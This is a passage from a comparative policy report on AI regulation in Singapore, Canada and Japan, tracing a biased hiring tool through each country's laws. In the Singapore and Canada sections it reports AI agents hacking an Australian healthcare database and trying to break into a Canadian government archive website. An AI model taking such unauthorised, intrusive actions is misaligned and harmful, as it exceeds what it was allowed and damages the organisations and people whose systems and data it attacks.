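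### Narrow statutes against single harms

Singapore legislates when a harm is specific and existing law does not deal with it.

**Election deepfakes.** Parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act in October 2024, about five weeks after the government introduced it. The Act bans online election advertising that uses digital means to show a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, if the result is realistic enough for some people to believe. The ban applies from the formal call of an election until polls close. The returning officer, who runs the election, can order people and platforms to remove the material. A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to one million Singapore dollars. An individual faces a fine of up to 1,000 dollars, up to a year in prison, or both.

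The ban is easy to apply because the period, the victims and the prohibited content are all clear. The same limits leave a lot outside the Act, such as a fake video of a minister published a month before the election.

**Online harms.** The Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 lets the police order online services to block content and accounts that they suspect are being used for crimes, including scams. It applies whether a person or a program wrote the scam message. In September 2025 the police ordered Meta to act against Facebook accounts and advertisements that impersonated senior officials, and threatened a fine of up to one million dollars. A newer law, the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, sets up an Online Safety Commission that can order platforms to act on complaints from victims of abuse such as harassment and the publication of private details. The commission is due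 by June 2026, according to Conventus Law.

Singapore amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 because the old rules assumed a human driver. The change allowed the transport minister to write special rules for trials of driverless vehicles. A company now needs the Land Transport Authority's permission to run a trial, which comes with conditions on matters such as insurance and data recording. The authority can withdraw permission if the company breaks those conditions.

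Only the election statute is mainly about AI, and even that one describes the content rather than the technology. Statutes written this way last longer. Edwin Tong, the law minister, said in July 2026 that Singapore no longer drafts laws only for today's technologies (CNA's *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented* (2026)).

### The hiring tool in a Singapore bank

A bank in Singapore buys the hiring tool that ranks women lower. The table shows the rules that apply at each layer.

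| Rule | What it means for the bank | Who can enforce it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework | Keep a recruiter involved and explain how the tool is used | Nobody | None |
| AI Verify | Test for bias, if the bank wants to | Nobody | None |
| MAS guidelines, from October 2027 | Manage the tool's risks, including the developer's part | MAS | No penalty for the breach itself, but MAS can demand changes and rate the bank as riskier |
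| Personal Data Protection Act | Protect applicants' data and use it only for reasonable purposes | Data protection commission | Up to one million Singapore dollars or 10% of turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher |
| Official fair employment guidelines | Hire on merit | Ministry of Manpower | Loss of the right to apply for foreign workers' permits |
| Workplace Fairness Act, not yet in force | Do not reject people because of their sex, age, race or other protected characteristics | Ministry of Manpower, and the candidate through a claim | Penalties and compensation |

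The fair employment guidelines are voluntary in the sense that they are not law. But a bank that breaks them can lose access to work permits, so banks that depend on foreign staff have a strong reason to comply.

No rule in the table requires the tool's developer to test it for bias, as the EU AI Act would, or requires the bank to do so before first use. The MAS controls due in 2028 come closest to filling these gaps.

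The rejected candidate is in a weaker position than she would be in Zurich or Bergen. Singapore's data protection law gives her no general right to ask for a human review of an automated decision. It also lets employers withhold opinions kept only to evaluate applicants, which might include the tool's score. She would probably have to complain without knowing that a program had ranked her. The Workplace Fairness Act may not help either if the tool marked her down for a career break without using her sex, because she would have to connect the decision to a protected characteristic.

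### Why the government has not passed a general law

The clearest official explanation came in July 2026, after Alex Yeo, an MP, asked what would make a high-risk use of AI warrant regulation and whether the government would require human oversight of automated decisions, for example in hiring. MDDI (2026) answered that the need for regulation depends on how a technology is deployed, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It said the government would act if those measures were inadequate and it could design a suitable response. The ministry cited the Workplace Fairness Act as its example for hiring and did not commit to mandatory oversight.

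Ministers have also argued that it is too early to fix the details. In February, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, another MP, Cai Yinzhou, asked about compulsory content filters and watermarks. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. In July Teo said the risks of AI agents are "honestly not completely well understood" (Young (2026), in *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

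The third reason is that guidance helps the government learn. The July reply described sector guidelines as a source of feedback for regulators considering future policy. MAS learned this way for eight years before it issued its guidelines.

These are good reasons not to write detailed technical rules yet. They apply less to simple duties, such as telling applicants that a program ranked them, because those duties don't depend on testing standards.

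Ministers' tone changed in autumn 2026. On 17 September, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reported Teo's view that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, and that no country can tackle AI safety alone. On 2 October, she called AI companies' own safeguards insufficient because malicious users can get around them by switching to openly available models (CNA, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*, 2026).

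Days later MPs asked how well Singapore could withstand AI agents, after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian healthcare database. Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). Her colleague Tan Kiat How told Parliament that existing rules apply to agents and that officials were reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). On 4 November Jasmin Lau, also of the digital ministry, said Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners to develop safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *'Who answers for AI agents?'*, 2026).

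The government now accepts that it needs more than it has. Its statements point towards adding to the existing layers. An aviation-style regime would be a big step beyond them, because aviation authorities certify aircraft before they fly and nobody in Singapore has a comparable power over AI models.

### Two objections

Critics argue that voluntary rules reach the companies that would have behaved well anyway. Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, put a version of this argument to the government in May 2026, when she asked what would cause it to turn the framework for AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The ministry named no trigger, replying that uses and safeguards are still evolving and that it would monitor them with sector regulators and adjust the framework as necessary.

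The government can fairly answer that companies that ignore the framework can still be punished for breaking data protection and employment rules. But the framework's advice on testing and human review is meant to prevent harm, and careless companies can skip it. A published trigger, such as a certain number of serious incidents or a low rate of testing in a survey, would answer much of the objection without a new law.

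The other objection is that sector rules miss uses of AI that fall between sectors. Suppose a recruitment agency uses the same hiring tool to find staff for a chain of shops. MAS supervises neither company, so no regulator expects anybody to list the tool, rate its risk or ask the developer for test results, though the general laws in the table still apply. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers is a harder case because it belongs to no traditional sector. IMDA's transparency guidelines for chatbots are only a voluntary baseline, as MDDI confirmed in a reply about uses that involve health, children or personal data.

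Singapore fills gaps in its sector rules with narrow statutes. Parliament can pass one once officials have identified a harm, as it did with election deepfakes. This works well for harms that people can see, but a biased hiring shortlist is harder to notice, so officials may never identify it as a harm that needs a statute.

### How many companies use the frameworks?

The published figures are counts of participants. More than 50 companies showed interest in the AI Verify pilot. In 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which looks after the toolkit, ran a trial that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. Participants found that ready-made test data rarely suited their own product, which matters for any regulator hoping to rely on standard tests. The best sign of uptake in a single sector is the finance consortium, which has 24 members.

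IMDA estimates that 14.5% of small and medium-sized companies and 62.5% of larger ones used AI in 2024, which amounts to tens of thousands of businesses. The participants in these projects are a very small share of those users, even if all of them follow the guidance. Other companies may read the frameworks without telling anyone, so the number that follow them is unknown.

There is less evidence of the approach's effects. Taking part in a pilot doesn't show whether a company changed its product or whether fewer people received unfair decisions. MAS's 2024 review is more informative because supervisors looked at what banks did, and it found practices good enough to recommend to others. But MAS chose the banks, and they already had a strict supervisor. The government could learn much more by asking a random sample of companies that use AI whether they tested for bias and what they changed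 as a result.

### What Singapore relies on

Singapore's approach depends partly on conditions that have little to do with AI.

The state is small and its agencies work closely together. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has chaired a National AI Council since February 2026, according to MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026). MAS alone supervises banking, insurance and securities, so one set of guidelines covers the whole financial sector. The UK splits this supervision between two main regulators.

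Parliament can also act fast because it has one chamber, where the governing party has held a large majority since independence. A government that can pass a statute in five weeks loses little by waiting to see which harms appear. Waiting is much riskier in Switzerland, where binding AI rules will probably not apply before 2029, so the case for a general rule that covers unforeseen harms is stronger there. However, passing a bill quickly gives opponents less time to find mistakes or to object to how much power it gives officials.

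Finally, regulators have strong informal influence. Banks and hospitals need licences, many employers need permits for foreign workers, and companies want good relations with agencies they deal with for years. Companies therefore have reason to meet regulators' expectations even when there is no penalty for ignoring them. Such expectations would have less influence where companies routinely challenge their regulators in court.

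Larger states have some of this leverage. Banks need licences everywhere, so any of the six countries could copy the MAS guidelines, and a financial regulator with good supervisors could do so without a new law. Regulating hiring outside finance this way is much harder. In Canada, the provinces regulate most private employment, so a federal ministry could write the guidance but could not take away a shop's right to recruit for ignoring it. Each of the ten provinces and three territories would have to decide whether to enforce it.

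## Drafting a cross-cutting law with binding duties: Canada

Canada tried to pass the kind of general law that Singapore has avoided. In June 2022 the federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have put binding duties on private companies in every sector, with large fines for breaking them. The bill died in January 2025 before either chamber of Parliament passed it.

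AIDA was the third part of Bill C-27. The other two parts rewrote Canada's private-sector privacy law and created a tribunal for privacy cases.

### The 2022 text

AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the bill's original wording under *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022). The bill covered AI systems in trade between provinces or with other countries. It did not apply to federal government institutions, or to products under the control of the defence minister or the intelligence agencies.

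Most of the duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, which the bill defined as systems that met criteria the cabinet would set later in regulations. A member of Parliament therefore could not tell from the text whether AIDA covered a hiring tool, a chess program or a music recommender.

Suppose the cabinet had decided that hiring tools were high-impact. Anyone who designed, developed, supplied or managed the tool counted as responsible for it, so the developer and the bank would have had much the same duties:

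1. assess whether the tool is high-impact, and record the reasons;
2. take measures to identify and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, and check that they work;
3. publish a plain-language description of the tool and of those measures;
4. notify the minister if the tool causes, or is likely to cause, material harm.

"Biased output" meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as sex, so it would have covered the lower ranking of women. But the bill gave the rejected candidate no rights of her own. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, points out that individuals could not file complaints under it (Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*). She also criticises the definition of harm, which covered physical or psychological injury, property damage and economic loss, but only to individuals. A tool that slightly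 lowers the chances of thousands of women may harm them as a group even if none of them could prove an individual loss.

The bill would have let a minister, by default the minister of industry, order a company to hand over records, pay for an audit, act on the audit's findings or stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also have named a senior official of the same department as AI and Data Commissioner and delegated most powers to that person, but the bill did not require a commissioner.

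A company that broke the duties above risked a fine of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum rose to 25 million dollars or 5% for worse conduct, such as recklessly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious injury and then did, and individuals could go to prison for that. For a company with revenue of two billion dollars, the maximum fines would be 60 million and 100 million. A company could defend itself by proving it had taken proper care. The bill also provided for administrative penalties, which need no criminal trial, but left the amounts to regulations.

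### The amendments of November 2023

François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, sent the House of Commons industry committee a rewritten version of the bill on 28 November 2023, 17 months after introducing it. Champagne (2023) wrote that the most consistent request from companies, researchers and members of Parliament had been for more clarity.

| Drafting choice | Bill of June 2022 | Amendments of November 2023 |
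|---|---|---|
| Which systems are high-impact? | Cabinet decides later | The Act lists seven classes of use, and cabinet can change the list after weighing set criteria |
| Who has which duties? | Everyone responsible for a system has similar duties | Separate duties for those who make a model, supply a system or run it |
| What about general-purpose systems? | No special rules | Their own duties, before and after release |
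| Who investigates? | The minister, who may delegate | The commissioner, who can enter premises and test systems |
| Who can order a company to withdraw a system? | The minister | The minister |

The seven classes were employment decisions (including hiring), access to services, biometric identification, the ranking and moderation of online content, health care and emergency services, decisions by courts and administrative bodies, and policing.

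The government also tried to avoid overlap between AIDA and other laws. It left out AI medical devices because Health Canada reviews them before sale. Before adding a class, the cabinet would have to consider whether existing law already regulated it adequately.

The separate duties suited the hiring tool much better. The developer would assess foreseeable harms, test its safeguards before the first sale, and write a manual for the bank. The bank would have people oversee the tool and let users report problems. If the bank had reason to think the developer had skipped a duty, it would have to make sure somebody carried it out. This would give Canada some influence over foreign developers through their Canadian customers, but a small employer could hardly test another company's model.

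#### General-purpose systems

ChatGPT appeared five months after the original bill, which had no special rules for systems like it. The amendments defined a general-purpose system as one designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields, including fields its makers had not thought of. Before releasing one in Canada, the developer had to:

- assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, reduce the risks and test the safeguards;
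- include features that let people oversee the system;
- make its best efforts to ensure that the public could recognise generated text, images, audio and video with free software;
- get a qualified third party to check all this.

The amendments did not require that outside check for a hiring tool, so in this respect they were stricter on general-purpose systems than on high-impact ones. If a system's safeguards against serious harm appeared to be failing, or there was a "near miss," whoever ran it also had to investigate and shut it down until the problem was fixed. The duties applied to a start-up's small chatbot as well as to the strongest model, although later regulations could have treated them differently.

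A company also had to tell people promptly when they might mistake its AI system for a human. This rule covered every AI system, whatever its class.

#### The commissioner

In his letter, Champagne acknowledged complaints that the minister had too much power and that a department responsible for economic development might have a conflict of interest. The amendments gave the commissioner the power to investigate, and to refuse a minister's request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for one. But the commissioner would still be an official of the department. If the minister did not appoint a commissioner, the minister would exercise the commissioner's powers.

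On the whole this was a much better bill. Champagne told the committee that it was "pivotal that we pass AIDA now", but the committee in effect had a new bill to study.

### How the bill died

The House of Commons sent C-27 to committee on 24 April 2023, and according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) it never left. The committee began voting on individual clauses in spring 2024, starting with the privacy part, and did not reach AIDA. The parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, the day Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation, and C-27 lapsed along with every other government bill that had not passed. Mark Carney's government, elected that April, did not bring AIDA back.

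AIDA died when the parliamentary session ended, but that explains little, because C-27, the bill that contained it, had been in Parliament for more than two and a half years. The EU needed a little over three years to pass the AI Act, a far longer text negotiated among 27 governments. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, argue that a series of missed opportunities delayed AIDA until it died. The minority government needed support from other parties, and the way it had prepared the bill made that support harder to get.

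### Faults of this bill

The bill's worst drafting fault was leaving its scope to regulations. Scassa called the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque". In the Commons, Elizabeth May of the Green Party called the definition of high-impact systems a tautology and asked when anyone would know what the bill meant (openparliament.ca). Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, made the same criticism of the duties on his blog (2023).

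The government called its approach agile because a cabinet can change regulations faster than Parliament can change a statute. Scassa replies that agile regulation depends on regulators who can learn and respond, and that leaving gaps in a law doesn't provide them. She is right at least about the definition of high-impact systems. The EU's draft of April 2021 already listed its high-risk uses, so the Canadian government could have included a list from the start.

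Limited consultation probably delayed AIDA more than anything else. Scassa reports that the bill surprised many people because the government had not discussed it publicly beforehand. Six months earlier, the prime minister's written instructions to the minister had mentioned AI standards and research but no AI law. By contrast, Canada built its privacy statute of 2000 on a code that various interested groups had already developed together. Malik, Solomun and colleagues also put public consultation first among their concerns in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*. Objections that officials could have heard before drafting came up in Parliament instead, and the government had to rewrite the bill there.

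Critics also objected to placing the regulator in the ministry that promoted the Canadian AI industry. Digital rights advocates complained that the enforcer lacked independence, according to The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*. A committee witness said the bill denied independent oversight altogether (openparliament.ca). The government could have avoided this dispute by using a body outside the ministry. Scassa suggests a stronger role for the Canadian Human Rights Commission in dealing with bias. The commissioner's office never opened, so no one knows whether the commissioner would have been lenient with Canadian companies.

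Bundling AIDA with privacy reform then lengthened the delay. The government had reasons to combine them, since hiring tools process personal data and one debate takes less time than two. But the same committee witness thought the privacy tribunal would kill enforcement of the new privacy law, an objection unrelated to AI. The Speaker let members vote on the AI part separately in April 2023, but the committee still received everything as one bill. A separate AI bill might also have failed, but the dispute over the privacy tribunal would not have been the cause.

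### Difficulties for any general AI law

Any government that writes a horizontal AI law would face some of AIDA's problems, because AI is already used in fields that have regulators. Scassa writes that AIDA could overlap with the work of Health Canada, Transport Canada, the securities regulators, the privacy commissioner and the human rights commission. The 2023 amendments addressed this through exclusions and by letting AIDA's commissioner and sector regulators share information. These measures were sensible, but a bank would still have had two supervisors.

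Such a law also has to delegate some of the detail, because no parliament can write test methods for hiring, policing and emergency care into one statute. Most of the duties in AIDA's amended version still depended on regulations, which the government expected to need about two years to write. Canada would have had to wait for these, just as the EU had to wait for its technical standards.

#### Federal and provincial powers

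The division of powers creates a further difficulty in federal states. Canada's provinces regulate health care and most private employment, while the federal Parliament controls banks, criminal law and trade that crosses provincial or national borders. Parliament therefore could not simply order every employer in the country to test its hiring software.

The drafters therefore tied AIDA to international and interprovincial trade. A Quebec developer that sold its tool only in Quebec would not have been covered, while a competitor with one customer in Ontario would have had to comply. Scassa notes that the competitor would also have had to follow both Quebec's and the federal rules on anonymised data.

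Constitutional law also gives the federal government a reason to prefer a general AI law. To decide whether a statute falls under the general power over trade, the Supreme Court of Canada considers, among other things, whether the statute concerns trade as a whole or a single industry. A law on AI in all commerce has a better chance under that test than a federal law on AI in hiring, which looks like employment law. Norway, Singapore and Japan have no comparable reason to prefer a general law.

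AIDA's constitutional position was uncertain, and no court ever ruled on it. In 2020 the Supreme Court split over a federal ban on genetic discrimination, which Scassa takes as a sign of how hard it is to fit new technological risks into the division of powers. The division of powers narrowed AIDA but was not what stopped it. Switzerland will have a related problem with its cantons, though the Council of Europe AI convention requires countries that ratify it to find a solution.

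### What applies instead

Since AIDA failed, companies and public bodies have had to rely on older laws and a mixture of newer rules.

The federal government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, as a stopgap until AIDA took effect. Companies that sign promise, among other things, to assess risks, test their systems and make AI-generated content recognisable. The code sets no penalty for breaking these promises. Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models, was among the first to sign, but Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were not.

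The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, binds federal departments. Before a department automates a decision, such as sorting visa applications, it must answer a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. Champagne cited the directive in his letter as a reason for leaving the government out of AIDA. But it is an internal policy, so it places no duties on banks or shops.

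The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final guideline on model risk for banks and insurers in September 2025. It takes effect in May 2027, five months before the first expectations in Singapore's guidelines for banks take effect. Financial institutions will have to list their models, including AI models, rate the risk of each and manage that risk throughout the model's life. The guideline probably covers a bank's hiring tool as well as its credit scores.

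Provinces have filled some gaps outside finance. Quebec's 2021 privacy law has given people rights over fully automated decisions since September 2023. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 staff that use AI to screen applicants have had to say so in public job advertisements. The rules for a hiring tool therefore depend on who uses it and where.

| Employer | Main rules | What the rejected woman can do |
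|---|---|---|
| Bank, anywhere in Canada | Canadian Human Rights Act, federal privacy law and, from May 2027, the model-risk guideline | Ask for her personal data, and complain to the federal human rights commission |
| Shop in Montreal | Quebec's human rights charter and privacy law | Learn that the decision was fully automated, ask for the main reasons and put her case to an employee |
| Shop in Toronto with 25 staff | Ontario's human rights code and its rule on job advertisements | Know in advance that AI screens applicants, and complain of discrimination |
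| Shop in Halifax | Nova Scotia's human rights law | Complain of discrimination, if she suspects it |

None of these rules requires the developer to test the tool before selling it, as AIDA would have. The applicant in Halifax is worst off, because federal privacy law covers job applicants only at federally regulated employers and Nova Scotia has no private-sector privacy law of its own. AIDA would have helped her indirectly if the developer sold across provincial borders.

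### Canada's position in late 2026

Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025 and soon said that the government would put less weight on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. He has kept to that approach, and in July 2026 he explained why the government wants Canadians to adopt AI and why the country needs digital alternatives under its own control (Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*).

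The government has nevertheless returned to legislation. In the last two weeks before Parliament's summer break, it launched a national AI strategy and introduced bills on online safety and privacy (Karadeglija 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

Bill C-34, the online safety bill of 10 June, would require companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly", with measures against harmful content and procedures for users at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence (paNOW, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of an AI safety organisation in Canada, called it an important first step whose effect will depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wants the government to go further and address chatbots that flatter their users (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*,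 2026).

Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June, is the government's third attempt to replace the old privacy law. Telecompaper's *Canada plans new legislation to update privacy law for digital economy* describes it as a key part of the AI strategy. According to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), the bill includes rights concerning automated decisions and fines of up to 25 million dollars or 5% of worldwide revenue, and will probably not take effect until about 2030. It was still pending when Parliament returned in September, according to Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026). If it keeps the present law's scope, it will help applicants at banks but not at the shop in Halifax.

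The government has corrected one of AIDA's faults by putting chatbots and privacy in separate bills. It also plans a new digital regulator for both subjects, but experts are divided over the plan, according to Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work*. The privacy commissioner, who is independent of the government, will not enforce the new privacy law, so the argument over who should supervise companies is likely to return.

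Neither bill is a general AI law. On 31 July Solomon also began a consultation on the transparency of AI systems (BNN Bloomberg's *Human or AI bot?* (2026)). The government had drafted a rule on this subject almost three years earlier, in its 2023 amendments to AIDA, which included a duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine.

#### The hacking reports

On 30 September the AI research firm Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada. The attempts, which Baystreet.ca's *A.I. Agent Tried To Hack Canadian Government Site* dates to 28 May and 9 June, were rudimentary and failed. Transluce said the tactics were consistent with earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI (The News International, *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hacks*, 2026). Canada's cyber security agency found no sign of a breach (Nichols,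 *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*, 2026).

The news came too late to influence the June bills and has had little effect on legislation so far. On 1 December Carney confirmed a later, more serious incident, in which attackers stole data from government networks, and warned that advances in AI are a growing threat to national security (Scripps News' *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack* (2026)). He called for international cooperation. He gave no specifics about the data (Global News' *Carney says some Canadian data has been ‘compromised’ in AI cyberattacks*), and nobody has publicly linked the theft to the failed attempts.

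AIDA might not have helped much against such agents. The 2022 text counted only harm to individuals, so an attack on a public archive would have counted only if someone suffered a personal loss. The 2023 amendments went further, because a failed hack could have shown that an agent's safeguards were not working and obliged its operator to investigate. But those duties applied only to systems already on the market, so a company running an agent as an internal experiment would not have had to report it.

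## Drafting a cross-cutting law without penalties: Japan

Japan's parliament passed a general AI law on 28 May 2025, less than five months after Canada's bill lapsed. The AI Promotion Act, which took full effect that September, applies to every sector and contains no fines. It made Japan the second major economy in the Asia-Pacific region with a comprehensive AI law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. In November 2026 the government outlined an amendment that would add penalties only for companies that provide the most capable AI.

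### What the Act requires

Most of the Act's 28 articles give instructions to the government. The table follows the Act's English version (2025) in Japanese Law Translation, a government database.

| Provision | What it requires | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | Try to use AI actively, and cooperate with national and local government measures | Every business that develops, provides or uses AI |
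| Article 13 | Issue guidelines in line with international norms | National government |
| Article 16 | Collect information on AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice | National government |
| Article 18 | Adopt a basic plan for AI by cabinet decision | Prime minister and cabinet |
| Articles 19–25 | Run a strategic headquarters that drafts the plan and coordinates ministries | Prime minister as chair, all other ministers as members |
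| Supplementary Article 2 | Review the Act and change it if necessary | Government |

*日本の AI 法制* (2026), a guide to the Act by the law firm One Asia Lawyers, points out that Article 7 is in substance the only article that concerns companies. Under it, businesses only have to "endeavor" to use AI, but they "must cooperate" with official measures. Neither duty carries a penalty.

Suppose a bank in Tokyo uses the hiring tool and it ranks women lower. Under Article 16, officials can ask the bank and the developer what happened, analyse the case and advise both to retest the tool. Article 7 obliges both to cooperate. If the developer refuses, officials cannot search its offices, fine it or order it to withdraw the tool. One Asia Lawyers cites press reports that the government is considering publicly naming companies in some cases, though the Act does not mention this.

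Article 16 has two other limits. The case analysis starts from an infringement that has already happened, so it suits cases like a biased shortlist better than the risk that a model will cause harm later. A committee of the Diet's lower house also asked the government to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy disclosure demands when it investigates.

The Act has no article on foreign companies. The responsible minister told the Diet in April 2025 that it covers those that do business with people in Japan, for example by offering AI services in Japanese.

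### Why the binding rules stay in sector laws

*人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (内閣府, 2025), a November 2025 overview from the Cabinet Office, describes the Act as an addition to criminal law and the laws of individual industries. The penalties remain in those laws, and the new Act organises the government's work on AI.

At working level, the headquarters has a council of senior officials that brings together the police, the financial regulator, the privacy commission and the casino regulator, according to the council's founding decision, 人工知能戦略本部's *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025). Japan therefore at least has a body responsible for assigning risks that belong to no office, which caused trouble in Switzerland's survey of federal offices.

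Leaving out penalties also made the Act much easier to draft. Canada's bill ran into trouble because it was unclear which systems were "high-impact". Japan could define AI very broadly, as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, because no company risks a fine by falling within the definition. But the Act also gives the rejected job applicant no rights she can enforce.

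The Equal Employment Opportunity Act protects her by forbidding employers to discriminate by sex in recruitment. It also relies on persuasion. The labour ministry can demand a report, advise the bank, recommend a change and publish the bank's name if it does not comply. The only fine, of up to 200,000 yen, is for failing to report or reporting falsely. Because the developer is not the employer, the Act does little to regulate the tool itself.

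### How Japan chose this law

Until 2025 Japan relied on guidance. It published principles for a human-centred AI society in 2019, and in April 2024 two ministries merged earlier advice into the AI Guidelines for Business.

In early 2024 Japan's government signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That February, 殿村 (Tonomura), 岡田 (Okada) and colleagues (2024) set out a legal framework for frontier models in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a draft for the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. By April the party's emphasis had changed. Its *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (自民党, 2024) proposed voluntary measures with only the minimum of binding law, and aimed to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country.

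An expert group worked on the question from July 2024. It met seven times, heard from 15 researchers, businesses and others, and published a draft for consultation. The draft attracted 4,557 comments, 93% of them from individuals (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果*, 2025). The final report came out on 4 February 2025.

Its summary, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ 概要*, gives two main reasons for acting: many people were anxious about AI, and Japan lagged behind other countries in developing and using it. In a government survey published in 2024, 9.1% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States. The group recommended a central strategy, official guidelines and government investigations, and left essential services to each industry's laws. The cabinet approved a bill within a month.

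Japan's wish to attract developers explains the absence of fines better than public anxiety about AI does. Public anxiety is at least as good a reason for binding rules, and the EU used the need for trust to justify its own Act. Timing also mattered, because the United States had revoked its executive order on AI in January 2025, and a strict Japanese law would have stood out more than it would have a year earlier.

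Committees of both houses of the Diet asked the government to consider regulation in proportion to risk if new dangers appeared that existing laws could not handle.

### The rules beneath the Act

In December 2025 the headquarters adopted the guidelines that Article 13 requires. They recommend that companies manage AI risks at board level, explain, within reasonable limits, where training data came from, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The more practical AI Guidelines for Business, last updated on 31 March 2026, add checklists and cover AI agents and robots. Neither document is binding.

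In April 2026 the economy ministry also published a guide to how existing civil law applies when AI causes damage. It distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that a person relies on instead of their own judgement. AI that scores job applicants for a bank would fall into the first group if a recruiter still reads every application, and into the second if the bank rejects everyone below a certain score.

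#### Medical devices

Much binding law lies outside the Act. For example, the law on pharmaceuticals and medical devices has covered software sold on its own since 2014, so it applies to software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays.

1. The developer establishes which of four risk classes the software belongs to.
2. For a new type of diagnostic program, it submits evidence of performance to the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, and the health minister decides whether to approve the program. Selling it without the necessary approval is a crime, with up to three years in prison, a fine of up to three million yen, or both.
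3. If the developer expects to retrain the program, it can ask the agency to confirm a plan of changes in advance. It can then notify the agency of each change within the plan instead of applying again.
4. After sale, the developer must report malfunctions that cause or could cause serious harm.

The doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. These rules give the developer a clear duty and an official the power to refuse, and neither exists for the hiring tool.

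Existing rules fit less well when a product falls near the boundary between sectors. In a March 2026 submission, *AI の社会実装において、障害となる又は不十分な効果をもたらす規制・制度についての情報提供*, the business federation 新経済連盟 (2026) described a program that predicts behavioural symptoms of dementia with about 80% accuracy and suggests care to prevent them. The federation listed it among products that existing rules hinder or fail to support. Such a program helps care workers, but it also comes close to medical judgement.

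#### Copyright

Suppose an illustrator finds that an image generator produces pictures very like hers. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, generally allows companies to copy works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner, so her claim about training will probably fail. She has a better claim about the output if a picture is similar to one of hers and derives from it. Knowing whether the developer trained on her pictures would help her prove derivation, but normally only the developer knows this.

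In August 2026 the government published a code that urges developers to disclose how they collect training data and also covers overseas companies that provide AI in Japan (The Japan Times, *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data*, 2026). Under its "comply or explain" method, a company either follows a principle or gives its reason for not doing so. Amber V's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026) reported that the Japanese public was sceptical because the code is not binding.

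The first filings support the sceptics. Five companies filed on 26 October, the opening day. Google and the Japanese company ABEJA both said they would not answer rights holders who ask about individual web addresses (春夏冬, 2026, *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*). Officials do not review the filings, though anyone can read them. The illustrator can therefore learn a company's general policy but not whether it used her pictures.

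The business federation 新経済連盟 had raised a related problem in its January comments on the draft code, *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）に対する提出意見案* (2026). It complained that the draft did not make clear what counted as an adequate explanation. Without a clear standard, almost any explanation will count as adequate.

### The basic plan and its revision

The cabinet adopted the first basic plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026, because it intends to revise the plan every year for now. The first plan aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The second focuses on AI agents and on redesigning work around AI. One Asia Lawyers highlights the second plan's commitments to use Article 16 investigations more quickly and to review the AI Promotion Act actively and continuously.

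Annual revision keeps the plan current but leaves little time for consultation. Businesses had less than a week to comment on the second plan, as the federation 新経済連盟 complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026).

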